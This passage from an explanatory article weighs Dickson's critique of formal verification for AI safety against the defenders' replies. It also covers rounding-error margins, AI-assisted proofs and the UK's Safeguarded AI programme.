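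In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes the second and fifth premises. He argues that a proof concerns symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the symbolic model matches it. The threats that people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve living organisms and whole societies, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. Even correct equations would need accurate data about the present state of the world, and those data don't exist. He thinks more capable AI would not solve this soon, because it would still lack the necessary measurements.

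Defenders, including Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, reply that the guarantee was always relative to a model. Engineers rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and add safety margins to allow for the errors. A world model can likewise be deliberately pessimistic and cover many possibilities instead of predicting one. It also needs to describe only what is relevant to the specification, so proving that a program never leaks a password does not require a theory of society.

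The same dispute arises on a smaller scale with rounding. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof can fail because its model of ordinary addition is slightly wrong, which is a simple case of Dickson's point. Murray's allowance D is the defenders' answer, which is to bound the mismatch and require a larger margin. This works for rounding because the published rules of floating-point arithmetic limit every error. The equations for a car also have fairly reliable error limits, but nobody knows how to calculate D for the spread of a new virus or the effect of a persuasive message on voters. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for software, hardware and well-understood machines, but much less convincing for the dangers that motivated the proposal.

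The fifth premise looks stronger in 2026 than it did when Dickson wrote, at least for proofs. Murray developed the machine-checked proofs behind the new certifier with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. AI has made it much easier to prove a statement once someone has formulated it. It has done less to show that the statement describes the world correctly, which was Dickson's main concern.

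The largest effort to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original plan was to fund specialised AI systems that would produce models and proofs. In 2025 the agency dropped that part and gave more priority to the mathematical tools, which general-purpose AI systems could use. The closed-loop guarantees of 2026 cover cruise control, aircraft encounters and similar tasks with a few state variables, and none comes close to covering a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world.
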